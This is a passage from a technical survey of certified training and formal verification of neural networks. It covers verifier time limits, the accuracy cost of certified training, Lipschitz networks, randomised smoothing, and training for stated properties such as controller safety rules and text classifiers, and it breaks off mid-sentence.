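Shorter time limits reduce verification time without changing which networks look best. On CIFAR-10, lowering the limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image preserved the fronts. At 2/255, verification time fell from 1,311 to 208 hours for MTL-IBP and from 1,585 to 227 hours for SABR. These figures give a factor of six to seven, although Kaulen and colleagues describe the saving as more than tenfold. On TinyImageNet, a limit of 250 seconds was needed to preserve the fronts. A shorter limit lowers the certified accuracy, so a final result still requires the long one.

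Even 1,000 seconds is often too little. Konstantin Kaulen contributed a benchmark called Challenging Certified Training to the 2026 verification competition, based on six networks trained with MTL-IBP. Ladner and colleagues list the results of running α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each:

| Data and ε | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts | Certified plus timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
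| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 30.17% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% |

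The ranking on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 could reverse if enough of the timed-out images are robust. If the same share of these images is robust on both networks, the wide network is more robust once that share exceeds 74%, because it is 5.76 points behind and has 7.75 points more timeouts. If none of the standard network's timed-out images are robust, 40% of the wide network's would be enough. At 8/255, an equal share could not reverse the ranking, because the two networks have almost the same number of timeouts.

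Waiting longer takes a lot of computing time. The 1,433 timeouts on the wide network alone took about 400 hours, or more than 16 days on one machine, without proving anything.

For the competition, Kaulen selected ten images per network, including three that had timed out during selection. The rules allowed an average of six minutes per problem. Of the 60 problems, α,β-CROWN solved 38, with 27 proofs and 11 counterexamples, and Vibecheck solved 33, with 22 proofs and 11 counterexamples. SuperSimple, which never splits, also found 11 counterexamples but no proofs. Although the selection favoured hard images, the results show that training with interval bounds no longer guarantees that interval-like methods are enough for the proof.

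Ladner and colleagues conclude that better training has limited practical value if nobody can verify the resulting networks in a reasonable time. Kaulen and colleagues recommend developing training methods that produce networks that take little compute to verify, instead of raising time limits to prove robustness for a few more images.

### Choosing a method

The results support different starting points depending on the radius, the verifier and whether clean or certified accuracy matters more:

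- For a small radius, a complete verifier and a priority on clean accuracy, start with SABR and a very small box.
- If certified accuracy matters more, start with MTL-IBP and an α of 0.001 to 0.002. The best settings at small radii also attacked over a region about twice the usual radius. On CIFAR-10, SABR is nearly as good.
- For a radius such as 8/255, start with IBP. It has fewer settings, and its search took less than half as long as MTL-IBP's. MTL-IBP is worth trying if a few tenths of a point in certified accuracy matter, or if clean accuracy should stay around 55% with as many proofs as possible.
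- If only fast bounds are available, include IBP and CROWN-IBP in the comparison even at small radii, and rank the networks with the verifier that will produce the final proofs.
- If an adversarially trained network with the same architecture already exists, try distillation. Each training step then needs only one extra run of the teacher.

When computing time is limited, Kaulen and colleagues advise shortening the verifier's time limit before cutting the number of training trials. About 50 trials in each of the three searches usually came close to the final front, but some important improvements appeared only after 75 trials.

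## What certified training costs in accuracy, and whether the cost can be avoided

Certified networks classify unaltered images less accurately than ordinary networks do, and the gap grows with the radius. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy falls from 91.3% with ordinary training to 83.54% for the best certified network at 2/255 and 53.69% at 8/255. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, the drop is only about a quarter of a percentage point.

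The loss of accuracy has three possible explanations. Interval bounds may rule out accurate networks, the images may not allow a classifier to be both accurate and robust, or training may fail to find good networks that exist.

### Accurate networks with tight intervals exist

A classical theorem states that neural networks can approximate any continuous function as closely as we like. Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019), in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, extended it to interval bounds. Take a continuous function f on a closed and bounded set of inputs, and any error δ > 0. Then there is a ReLU network such that, for every box of inputs in the set,

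[l + δ, u − δ] ⊆ (IBP's output interval) ⊆ [l − δ, u + δ]

where l and u are the lowest and highest values of f on the box. IBP therefore overestimates the range by at most δ at each end.

The function f can itself be a trained network. So if an accurate and robust classifier exists, there is also a network that has almost the same scores and that IBP can prove robust, as long as the classifier's margins don't come too close to zero.

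Two networks can compute the same function and still have different intervals. Baader and colleagues use a function that is 1 up to x = 0, falls to 0 at x = 1 and stays there. Here are two ways to write it:

1 − ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1) and ReLU(1 − ReLU(x))

For x between 0 and 2, IBP gives the interval [−1, 2] for the first formula and the exact interval [0, 1] for the second.

The proof of the theorem cuts f into horizontal slices of height δ/2 and builds each slice from small networks that return 1 on one box of a fine grid and fall to 0 just outside it. Clipping stops the interval for a slice from exceeding the slice's height. For any input box, IBP is imprecise on at most four slices, two near l and two near u, so the error is at most δ at each end.

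This construction is too large to use for images. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so even a grid with two points per value has about 10⁹²⁵ points. In *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks*, Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues (2020) extended the theorem to other activation functions and showed that, under standard assumptions, no efficient construction exists in general. Such a construction would make it possible to compute the range of any given network efficiently, and even approximating that range is NP-hard. But this is a worst-case result, and training only needs tight intervals around the images and doesn't have to reproduce a given network.

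### Three points that defeat intervals

Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*. Their data are three points on a line, and the network should give a positive score to 0, which is in one class, and negative scores to −2 and 2, which are in the other. The regions around the points touch when the radius reaches 1. They prove that no ReLU network of any size or shape exists for which IBP can prove all three points robust at every radius below 1.

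Suppose such a network existed. Its score would be positive between −1 and 1 and negative just outside, so it would be 0 at −1 and at 1. Mirman and colleagues show that if a network returns the same value at two points, IBP's output for some interval strictly between them contains that value. IBP's output would therefore contain 0 for some interval inside (−1, 1), so the proof for the middle point would fail at some radius below 1.

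The two theorems are compatible because only one of them fixes the radius before choosing the network. At a radius of 0.99, the function 1 − |x| is at least 0.01 on the middle region and at most −0.01 on the outer ones. By the approximation theorem, some network has IBP bounds within 0.005 of this function's range on each region, which is enough to prove all three points robust. A radius of 0.999 needs a more precise network. Every radius below 1 has a suitable network, but no single network works for all of them. When Wang and colleagues apply their theorem to classifiers, they assume the score never reaches the decision threshold inside any region, which excludes touching regions of different classes.

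Mirman and colleagues present their result as an explanation for the accuracy gap. It could explain the gap only if regions of different classes in real datasets touched or nearly touched.

They also prove a result that doesn't need touching regions but applies only to networks with one hidden layer. The points lie two units apart on a line, with alternating labels, and the network must score exactly 1 or −1 at each. For a radius α of at most 1, IBP cannot prove such a network robust on ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more points. At α = 0.5, the proof is impossible for nine points, although a network with one hidden layer can be robust on all nine, so interval proofs can require more depth than robustness itself does.

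Tighter relaxations have limits too. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) proves that relaxations that treat neurons one at a time cannot give exact bounds for any network that computes certain simple functions of several inputs. Mao and colleagues note in their work on multi-neuron relaxations that the larger of two numbers is one such function. But a lower bound only has to be positive, not exact, to prove robustness, so these results don't rule out accurate certified networks either.

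### Whether the images set a ceiling

If a picture of a cat and a picture of a dog differ by less than 2ε in every pixel value, some image lies within ε of both, so no classifier can be correct and robust on both pictures. Zhang and Sun (2024) argue in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* that such conflicts limit certified accuracy.

The Bayes error is the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve. It is one minus the probability of each input's most likely class, averaged over all inputs, so it is above zero when the same input can belong to more than one class. Zhang and Sun's example is a photograph that looks like a cat but might show the back of a dog.

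Zhang and Sun describe robustness as requiring each image to share its label with the whole region around it. This requirement blurs the distribution of each class, and they prove that blurring can't reduce the Bayes error, the lowest error any classifier can achieve. On an artificial two-dimensional dataset, blurring with a radius of 0.15 raised the Bayes error from 5.39% to 9.66%. To calculate a ceiling on certified accuracy, they also exclude inputs too close to a boundary between the blurred classes. The ceiling for CIFAR-10 is 67.49% at a radius of 2/255.

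The MTL-IBP network with the highest certified accuracy at that radius has since reached 66.04%, and the verifier left another 6.58% of images undecided. If more than about 22% of those images are robust, the network's true robust accuracy already exceeds the ceiling.

The ceiling is also only an estimate, because nobody knows the true distribution of photographs. Zhang and Sun use kernel density estimation, which places a smooth bump on each known image and adds them up. Each image has 3,072 dimensions and each class has a few thousand images, so the estimated overlap between classes may depend more on the width of the bumps than on the photographs.

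A more serious problem is that the formula for the ceiling applies the radius twice. It takes inputs that blurring has already moved by up to ε and allows them to move by another ε. Suppose two classes have one input each, at 0 and 2.5, and the radius is 1. A threshold at 1.25 classifies both inputs correctly and robustly, so the best possible robust accuracy is 100%. Blurring spreads the classes over [−1, 1] and [1.5, 3.5], and blurring again makes them overlap between 0.5 and 2. A quarter of each once-blurred class lies in this overlap, so the formula gives a ceiling of 75%. The figure of 67.49% is therefore weak evidence of a real limit.

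There is better evidence that images of different classes in standard datasets are far enough apart for a classifier to be both accurate and robust. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) proves that if the classes are far enough apart, some classifier is correct and robust on every example. For two classes, let d₁ and d₂ be the distances from an input to the nearest example of each class, and suppose the classifier predicts class 1 when d₂ − d₁ is positive. If examples of different classes are always at least 2r apart, then at an example of class 1, d₁ is 0 and d₂ is at least 2r. Moving the input by less than r changes each distance by less than r, so d₂ − d₁ changes by less than 2r and stays positive. *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification* (Leino, 2023) cites this work as showing that standard datasets are separated at far larger radii than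 researchers usually try to certify.

Zhang and Sun reply that photography and compression lose information, so some uncertainty is unavoidable. They point out that human annotators disagreed about the labels of more than a third of the CIFAR-10 images they were shown. But the benchmark counts only one label per image as correct, and ordinary networks predict that label for more than 95% of images, so ambiguity alone can't explain a clean accuracy of 53.69%.

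Separation concerns only a fixed set of examples. A classifier that compares pixels with stored images can be perfectly robust on those images and still do badly on new ones. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) argues that the difficulty is in learning robust classifiers that generalise well, and finds that the amount of training data matters a great deal. That study mostly used Lipschitz networks, which come with a different kind of guarantee.

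### Limiting how fast the scores can change

A Lipschitz constant is a limit on how fast a function can change. If F(x) is the list of class scores, L is a Lipschitz constant when

‖F(x′) − F(x)‖ ≤ L · ‖x′ − x‖ for all inputs x and x′.

Here ‖·‖ is the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The score of the true class minus the score of another class equals F multiplied by a vector with one entry of 1, one entry of −1 and zeros elsewhere. That vector has length √2, so the difference between the scores can change by at most √2 · L · ‖x′ − x‖. The prediction therefore stays the same for every change smaller than

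certified radius = margin / (√2 · L).

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on these networks, gives this formula and versions for other norms. With L = 1, the ship photograph's margin of 1.5 gives it a certified radius of 1.06.

We can bound L by multiplying together the most each layer can stretch a vector. In the two-neuron example, the first layer stretches every vector by √2, the ReLUs stretch nothing, and the last layer stretches by at most √2, so the margin changes at a rate of at most 2. This limit applies directly to the margin, so the formula doesn't need its factor of √2, and the certified radius is 2.5/2 = 1.25. That radius is exact because the nearest counterexamples start at (1.25, 0). Unlike IBP, this bound keeps the cancellation of x₂.

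On ordinary networks the product is usually far too large, because successive layers rarely stretch the same direction. Most Lipschitz networks therefore use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect vectors without changing their length, so that L is at most 1. Brau and colleagues describe three ways to get them:

- Add a penalty on matrices that are not orthogonal. This leaves them only nearly orthogonal, so the limit on L is no longer strict.
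- Compute the weights from free parameters with a formula that always gives an orthogonal matrix or one that never stretches a vector.
- Use an optimiser that moves only from one orthogonal matrix to another.

Training must also produce large margins, since a network with L = 1 and tiny margins has correct certificates that cover only perturbations too small to be useful. A suitable loss penalises any margin below √2 · L · ε.

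Certifying a prediction takes a single run of the network, without the search that interval-trained networks often need. But the approach restricts the architecture. The attention layers in transformers have no Lipschitz constant, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports higher certified accuracy for its network than for earlier Lipschitz networks in almost every comparison. The network replaces convolutions with shifts of features to neighbouring positions, and its optimiser keeps the matrices orthogonal. The table includes results on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Radii are in the ℓ2 norm, and accuracies are in per cent.

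| Data | Parameters | Generated images | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | At 72/255 | At 108/255 | At 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 64 million | no | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 256 million | no | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 256 million | yes | 88.2 | 79.2 | 68.0 | 54.9 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 512 million | yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 | – |
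| TinyImageNet | 256 million | no | 45.5 | 35.0 | 25.9 | 18.0 | – |
| ImageNet, trained for 36/255 | 2 billion | no | 57.0 | 41.2 | – | – | – |
| ImageNet, trained for 1 | 2 billion | no | 41.0 | – | – | – | 22.4 |

Lipschitz networks lose accuracy too. The two ImageNet networks have the same size and design, but the one trained for a radius seven times as large is 16 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images. On CIFAR-10, however, the largest network is 92.7% accurate on unaltered images, which is close to the accuracy of ordinary networks.

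### Too few neurons and too few images

A network may need more neurons to be provably robust than to be robust. Leino shows this with two classes whose boundary forms a right angle at the origin. Two neurons can compute the score max(x₁, x₂), which gives exactly this boundary. The score changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, so its value of 0.8 at the point (0.8, 0.8) certifies a radius of 0.8. The nearest point of the boundary is the origin, 1.13 away, so the input is robust at radius 1, but the certificate is too small to prove it.

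Fixing this without moving the boundary requires a score that follows a smooth curve around the corner, which a ReLU network can only approximate with many flat pieces. In Leino's experiment, 20 hidden neurons were still too few, and certifying nearly all the points took 200, a hundred times as many as are needed to represent the boundary.

The problem can be much worse in higher dimensions. Leino considers a corner where d flat boundaries meet at right angles, and a cube of side ε just opposite it. The simple score certifies no point in the cube at radius ε, although only points within ε of the corner are non-robust. The share of the cube that is robust but unproved is about 21% in two dimensions and over 99% in ten.

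When the network was too small, training made the corner less sharp instead of leaving many robust points unproved. Leino suggests that this under-fitting may partly explain the low clean accuracy of certified networks. SABR and MTL-IBP improve on pure IBP at small radii, which suggests that interval training can also constrain a network too much.

Hu and colleagues tested networks of different sizes on 400 ImageNet classes at an ℓ2 radius of 1. With 32 layers, increasing the width from 1,024 to 4,096 raised clean accuracy from 40.5% to 51.7% and certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%. Increasing the depth from 32 to 128 layers at a width of 2,048 helped less, raising certified accuracy from 26.2% to 26.8%.

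On CIFAR-10, which has far fewer images, enlarging the network alone, from 64 to 256 million parameters, raised clean accuracy by 3.5 points but lowered certified accuracy at radius 108/255 by 2.6 points. Hu and colleagues attribute the drop to robust overfitting, in which a network becomes robust on its training images but less so on new ones.

Hu and colleagues then added images generated by a diffusion model to the training data. For the network with 256 million parameters, this raised clean accuracy by 3.2 points and certified accuracy by 6.0, 9.2 and 11.6 points at the three radii. Then doubling the network's size added 4.5 points of clean accuracy but less than one point of certified accuracy at the two larger radii. A shortage of data therefore explains a good part of the accuracy lost to certified training on CIFAR-10, especially at larger radii. They also list results for an earlier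 Lipschitz network on ImageNet, where generated images added about three points to both clean and certified accuracy.

Interval-trained networks may not benefit as much from extra width, since the verifier timed out on many more inputs for the wide CNN-7 than for the standard one at 2/255. A Lipschitz certificate avoids these timeouts because it takes one run of the network at any width.

### Voting over noisy copies

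Randomised smoothing certifies robustness without analysing the network's layers. It adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the image, classifies each copy and returns the most common prediction. The guarantee applies to that result, not to the network's prediction on the original image. As Brau and colleagues explain, the method works with any classifier, whatever its architecture.

Suppose that the winning class gets a share p of the votes, with noise of standard deviation σ, and that an attacker moves the image by an ℓ2 distance r. The share falls fastest if the classifier's boundary is flat and at right angles to the move. Even then, the remaining share is

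Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. This stays above one half as long as r is less than σ · Φ⁻¹(p), which is the certified radius. With σ = 0.5 and p = 99%, the radius is 1.16.

In practice p is unknown, and sampling gives only a lower limit that holds with high probability. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same class, p is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, and the certified radius is 2.46σ. If 100,000 copies all agree, the radius is 3.81σ. So even when all copies agree, a hundred times as much computation increases the radius by only about half. Stronger noise also increases the radius, but it hides more of the image and so tends to reduce accuracy.

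A smoothing certificate can therefore take thousands of runs of the network and still has a small chance of being wrong. A Lipschitz network needs only one run. But Leino wrote in 2023 that smoothing clearly outperformed deterministic methods in certified accuracy. Leino suggests this may be partly because averaging over noise smooths corners in the decision boundary, which lets the certificate follow the curved edge of the robust region. On ImageNet, researchers often test smoothing at an ℓ2 radius of 1, where the best LipNeXt network certifies 22.4% of images.

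### Why these figures cannot be ranked against ℓ∞ results

LipNeXt's certified accuracy of 81.7% on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 is not directly comparable with MTL-IBP's 66.04% at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, because the two figures cover different changes to the image. The ℓ∞ region allows all 3,072 values to move by two brightness steps at once, which is an ℓ2 distance of √3072 · 2/255, or about 111/255. That is about three times the ℓ2 radius. The ℓ2 region allows a single value to move by 36 steps, which the ℓ∞ region forbids, so neither region contains the other. Figures from smoothing also differ because they hold only with high probability and describe the network's majority vote over noisy copies of the image, not its output on the image itself.

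An ℓ2 guarantee can be converted to an ℓ∞ guarantee at a smaller radius, because an ℓ2 region of radius r contains the ℓ∞ region of radius r/√3072. The largest LipNeXt network has a certified accuracy of 55.8% at an ℓ2 radius of 108/255, so its certified accuracy is at least 55.8% at an ℓ∞ radius of 1.95/255. In *CTBENCH*, pure IBP training reached about the same certified accuracy at 2/255, but with a clean accuracy of about 67% instead of 92.7%. MTL-IBP's best network has a certified accuracy ten points higher than LipNeXt's converted figure, but its clean accuracy is nine points lower than LipNeXt's.

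The comparison shows that a network can keep most of its clean accuracy and still be provably robust on more than half of CIFAR-10 at nearly 2/255. Proving robustness at 8/255 with the same conversion would require an ℓ2 radius of about 443/255, four times the largest that Hu and colleagues report for CIFAR-10. The comparison does not show which training method is better, because the LipNeXt network is very large, was trained on generated images, and may be more robust in the ℓ∞ norm than the conversion can prove.

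## Training for a stated property: controllers, text and logical rules

A verifier can prove properties other than robustness, for example that a controller keeps a car on the road or that a chatbot recognises every question about whether it is human. Certified training on images raises the proved share because its loss comes from a bound on the same property that the verifier later checks. This suggests that training a network for a property will make it provably satisfy that property more often. Experiments support this for some ways of turning a property into a loss, but other ways have left the proved share at zero.

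### Turning a rule into a loss

In *Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2024), the example is a car on a straight road six metres wide. A crosswind pushes the car sideways, and a sensor measures its position with an error of up to 0.25. At each step, a network receives the current reading c and the previous reading q, and returns a change v in the car's sideways velocity. Using Agda, a program that checks mathematical proofs, Daggitt and colleagues proved that the car never leaves the road if the wind speed never shifts by more than 1 per step and the network obeys one rule:

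if c and q both lie between −3.25 and 3.25, then −1.25 < v + 2c − q < 1.25.

The term 2c − q is the car's next position if it moves by the same amount as in the last step. The network's output, added to that position, must be within 1.25 of zero.

Vehicle is a language for writing such a rule once, in metres. Its compiler turns the rule into a loss for training, queries for the verifier Marabou and a statement that Agda can use. Marabou is a complete verifier developed from Reluplex. For the car, it gets two queries, one for readings at which v + 2c − q is too high and one for readings at which it is too low. If neither query has a solution, the rule holds for all permitted readings.

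The loss comes from a differentiable logic, a set of formulas that turn a rule into a number that training can reduce. In DL2, an early logic of this kind, a ≤ b becomes max(a − b, 0), "and" becomes a sum and "or" becomes a product. Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, propose an alternative, QLL. There a ≤ b becomes a − b, which is negative when the comparison holds with room to spare, and "and" becomes a smooth maximum:

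(1/p) · ln(eᵖᵃ + eᵖᵇ)

The larger p is, the closer this comes to the larger of a and b. With s = v + 2c − q, and ignoring the difference between < and ≤, the car's rule becomes

DL2: max(s − 1.25, 0) + max(−1.25 − s, 0)

QLL with p = 1: ln(e^(s − 1.25) + e^(−1.25 − s))

Here are both losses for two pairs of readings, with invented network outputs:

| c | q | v | s | Rule | DL2 loss | QLL loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
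| 1 | 0.5 | −1 | 0.5 | holds | 0 | −0.44 |
| 2 | 0 | −2 | 2 | broken | 0.75 | 0.77 |

Both losses push v down where the rule is broken. Where the rule holds, the DL2 loss is flat and has no effect on training, but the QLL loss keeps pushing s towards 0, the middle of the allowed range. The extra distance from the limits can help with verification later, because a verifier with loose bounds can prove the rule only if s is well within the range.

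Training normally evaluates these losses at single points that an attack finds. A sound version would bound s over a whole box. For example, if c lies between 0.9 and 1.1, q lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and interval arithmetic puts v between −2.2 and 0.2, then s lies between −1 and 2. The DL2 loss is 0.75 at that upper limit but 0 at the centre of the box.

Daggitt and colleagues proved that Vehicle's loss and its queries express the same property, but they note that training on the loss does not guarantee that the network will satisfy it. Without such a tool, people write the loss and the queries separately. In *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) report that mismatches between the two occur even for simple robustness properties. They also report that a robustness property that takes one line of mathematics can take a couple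 of thousand lines in VNN-LIB, the usual query format. The new version used at the 2026 competition has a formal grammar and, as Ladner and colleagues explain, can express nonlinear conditions and properties of several networks at once.

### Four properties called robustness

Even "robustness" can mean different things in training and in verification. Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, compare four definitions, each of which must hold over the whole region around an image:

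- Classification robustness: the correct class keeps the highest score, so the margin stays positive.
- Strong classification robustness: the score of the correct class stays above a fixed threshold.
- Standard robustness: the output changes by at most δ.
- Lipschitz robustness: the output changes by at most L times the change in the input.

Lipschitz robustness implies standard robustness with δ = Lε, but standard robustness and classification robustness do not imply each other. A small change to an image that lowers the probability of the correct class from 51% to 49% barely changes the output but may flip the prediction. If the probability instead rises to 91%, the prediction stays correct despite a large change in the output. A network that returns the same scores for every image has perfect standard and Lipschitz robustness but is useless as a classifier. If no score can change by more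 than δ, the margin can fall by at most 2δ, so standard robustness guarantees the prediction only where the margin exceeds 2δ.

Casadio and colleagues trained small networks, with one hidden layer of 30 neurons, for three of these properties. They then ran Marabou at ε = 0.1 on 200 test images each from Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and a set of German traffic signs. Each cell gives the share of images for which Marabou proved the property, first for clothing and then for traffic signs.

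| Trained for | Classification robustness | Standard robustness | Lipschitz robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 1.5% / 0.5% | 0.5% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Strong classification robustness | 2.0% / 1.0% | 1.0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Standard robustness | 2.0% / 3.0% | 65.8% / 24.0% | 0% / 0% |
| Lipschitz robustness | 34.0% / 4.5% | 100% / 97.0% | 0% / 0% |

Training for standard robustness raised the share of clothing images for which that property could be proved from 0.5% to 65.8%, consistent with the general claim, but classification robustness could be proved for only one more image. Training for Lipschitz robustness produced no proofs of Lipschitz robustness, yet it worked best for proving the other two properties.

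The settings explain part of this. With L = 10 and ε = 0.1, Lipschitz training targeted an output change of at most 1, while the standard robustness training in these experiments allowed 10. A margin of 2 instead of 20 would therefore have been enough to protect the prediction. Proving the Lipschitz property itself is much harder because the limit shrinks with the input change. For example, an input change of 0.001 may move the output by only 0.01.

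The poor result for strong classification robustness may also come from its threshold of 0.52. A threshold above one half guarantees that the correct class scores highest only if the scores are probabilities, which add up to 1. The networks returned scores between −100 and 100, so another class could still score higher.

### Fewer violations found, or more proofs

Most training of this kind penalises violations at sampled points, but random samples rarely reveal violations. Casadio and colleagues found that standard robustness held for 100% of random changes and strong classification robustness for over 98%, so they measured success with attacks and Marabou instead. Attacks find more violations, but a network penalised for those violations can still learn only to resist that attack.

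*A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (2026) points out that existing differentiable logics differ greatly and that it is unclear which is best for training. Flinkow and colleagues compared seven of them, using the same formula for training and verification. They trained small convolutional networks with five random seeds per logic and gave Marabou 30 seconds per problem. The table shows average results for classification robustness on MNIST at ε = 0.2, in per cent. Of the two attacks, one followed the gradient of the loss used in training, and the other always used the QLL loss.

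| Logic | Clean accuracy | Withstood attack on own loss | Withstood attack on QLL loss | Proved | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 97.6 | – | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gödel | 97.5 | 94.7 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| STL | 97.7 | 68.5 | 8.2 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| DL2 | 97.1 | 70.4 | 23.1 | 10.4 | 26.4 |
| QLL | 96.1 | 67.7 | 67.8 | 46.0 | 30.0 |

Gödel logic uses truth values between 0 and 1 and takes the smaller one for "and". When a network was trained with it, the QLL attack broke almost every image and Marabou proved none, although Gödel logic's own attack makes it look like the best method in the table. Once the rule holds at a point, the Gödel loss is flat there, so an attack that starts from that point has no gradient to follow. Athalye and colleagues broke image defences that had depended on the same weakness in attacks.

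QLL raised the number of proofs, but for this property its loss is almost the same as the cross-entropy that adversarial training uses. The two are identical when p = 1. The networks in the table used p = 5, which multiplies the score differences in the cross-entropy formula by 5 and divides the result by 5. This part of the comparison mainly shows that the other logics are poor substitutes for cross-entropy.

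QLL is more useful for rules that have no standard loss. One such rule for Fashion-MNIST is that no small change may make an item of clothing score higher as footwear than as its true class, or the reverse. At ε = 0.1, the proved share was 19.0% with ordinary training, 31.0% with DL2 and 97.4% with QLL (p = 1). Accuracy fell from 87.4% with ordinary training to 84.4% with QLL. None of these losses contained a sound bound, so a penalty on sampled violations can produce many proofs when the network is small, the loss does not go flat and the verifier is complete.

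The gain is not reliable, though. For photographs of dice, the rule was that the network must predict exactly one of each pair of opposite faces. Ordinary training gave a proved share of 6.2%, five of the seven logics gave less, and QLL gave only 14.7%. Results also varied widely between seeds. DL2's average of 10.4% on MNIST has a standard deviation of 21.6 points, so one of the five runs probably produced most of the proofs. Certified training still does better on plain robustness. At ε = 0.1, half the training radius, the QLL networks had a proved share of 88.2%, compared with over 98% for certified training on the much larger CNN-7.

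A high proved share means little if the property is weak. Flinkow and colleagues also trained for strong classification robustness on MNIST at ε = 0.1, requiring the correct class to score at least 0.7. Training with QLL raised the proved share from 2.0% to 93.4%. But the scores were not probabilities and the property did not limit the other classes' scores, so adding a large enough constant to every score would make the property true everywhere without changing any prediction.

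Many results for controllers come only from attacks. In *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning*, Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues (2025) trained a network to steer a gliding drone by shifting its centre of mass. One rule required a moderate output whenever the drone was near its intended path at a suitable angle. After ordinary training, attacks broke the rule at every test point. After training with DL2, they failed to break it at 95.3% of test points, but the controller's typical error nearly tripled, from 0.00036 to 0.00104 on an output range of 0.012. Some logics badly misled their own attacks on MNIST, so a figure like 95.3% still needs to be checked with a verifier.

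### Text: choosing the region

Every point in the region that a verifier checks around an image is itself a possible image. A text classifier, however, usually works on an embedding, a list of numbers that another network computes from a sentence, and most lists near an embedded sentence do not correspond to any sentence. A proof about text can therefore be correct and cover almost nothing that a user would type.

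Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, study two classifiers where missed cases matter. One has to recognise questions about whether the user is talking to a machine, and the other has to recognise medical questions. Their tool ANTONIO builds verification problems from paraphrases:

1. Make variants of each sentence by introducing typing errors, changing words, or having a language model rephrase the sentence.
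2. Compute the embedding of the sentence and of each variant.
3. Enclose these points in a box with its own lower and upper limit in every dimension.
4. Train the classifier on the worst points that PGD finds inside the boxes.
5. Run a verifier on the boxes.

They judge the result by the share of regions proved and by how well the proved regions cover new sentences with the same meaning. When equal-sided regions around single sentences are small enough to prove easily, they contain hardly any other sentences, and enlarging them to cover more makes them harder to prove. Boxes around paraphrases did better on both measures. Comparing volumes showed that the gain came partly from the boxes' size and partly from their shape.

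Rotating a box can make it fit the paraphrases more closely. Suppose they fill a narrow diagonal strip 1.4 units long and 0.1 wide. A rotated rectangle around the strip has an area of 0.14, while an unrotated one has an area of more than 1, most of it empty. The rotation doesn't make verification harder, because it is linear and can be merged into the first layer's weights.

Training on the boxes also raised the proved share more than adding the variants to the training data or running PGD on equal-sided regions. Casadio and colleagues found that more sophisticated variants helped more. Networks trained on sentences from Polyjuice, a language model that rewrites sentences, were easier to verify whatever shape of region the verifier used, and the proved regions covered new sentences just as well. Here it helps to train on the region that the proof will cover, provided that the region reflects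 what people write.

A proof can guarantee the wrong answer if the region it covers is badly made. Casadio and colleagues had the language model Vicuna rephrase a message in which the writer says they like chatting to humans and asks whether the chatbot is one. Vicuna returned "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks whether the chatbot is human. If a region contains the embedding of that sentence, a successful proof guarantees that the classifier will treat it as asking whether the chatbot is a machine. The embedding model can cause the same problem by placing sentences with different meanings close together.

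The proof also covers only the classifier, not the embedding model in front of it, so the embedding of a new paraphrase may lie outside every proved region. The same limit applies to any benchmark whose problems are defined as boxes of embeddings. Ladner and colleagues list one text benchmark, safeNLP, in the 2026 competition. Solving a problem of this kind does not show which sentences have embeddings inside the box.

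### Controllers: proving stability over a whole region

Controllers often have only a few inputs, and their owners need a guarantee for a whole range of states, not for small regions around examples. One such guarantee is Lyapunov stability, which uses an energy-like function V of the system's state x. V is zero at the target state and positive everywhere else. If V falls by a fixed proportion at every step, the system converges to the target. For example, if V(x) = x² and each step halves x, V falls to a quarter of its previous value each time.

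In *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (2024), Shi, Li and colleagues train a controller and V together. With x′ as the next state, they require that for every x in a box B,

if V(x) < ρ, then V(x′) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) and x′ stays in B.

Here κ is the required rate of decrease. The states with V(x) < ρ form the region of attraction, from which the system provably reaches the target.

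Earlier methods searched for states that broke the condition and trained on them. Shi and colleagues' method, CT-BaB, instead trains on a sound bound, computed with linear relaxations like CROWN's. A single bound over all of B would be far too loose, so the method applies branch and bound during training:

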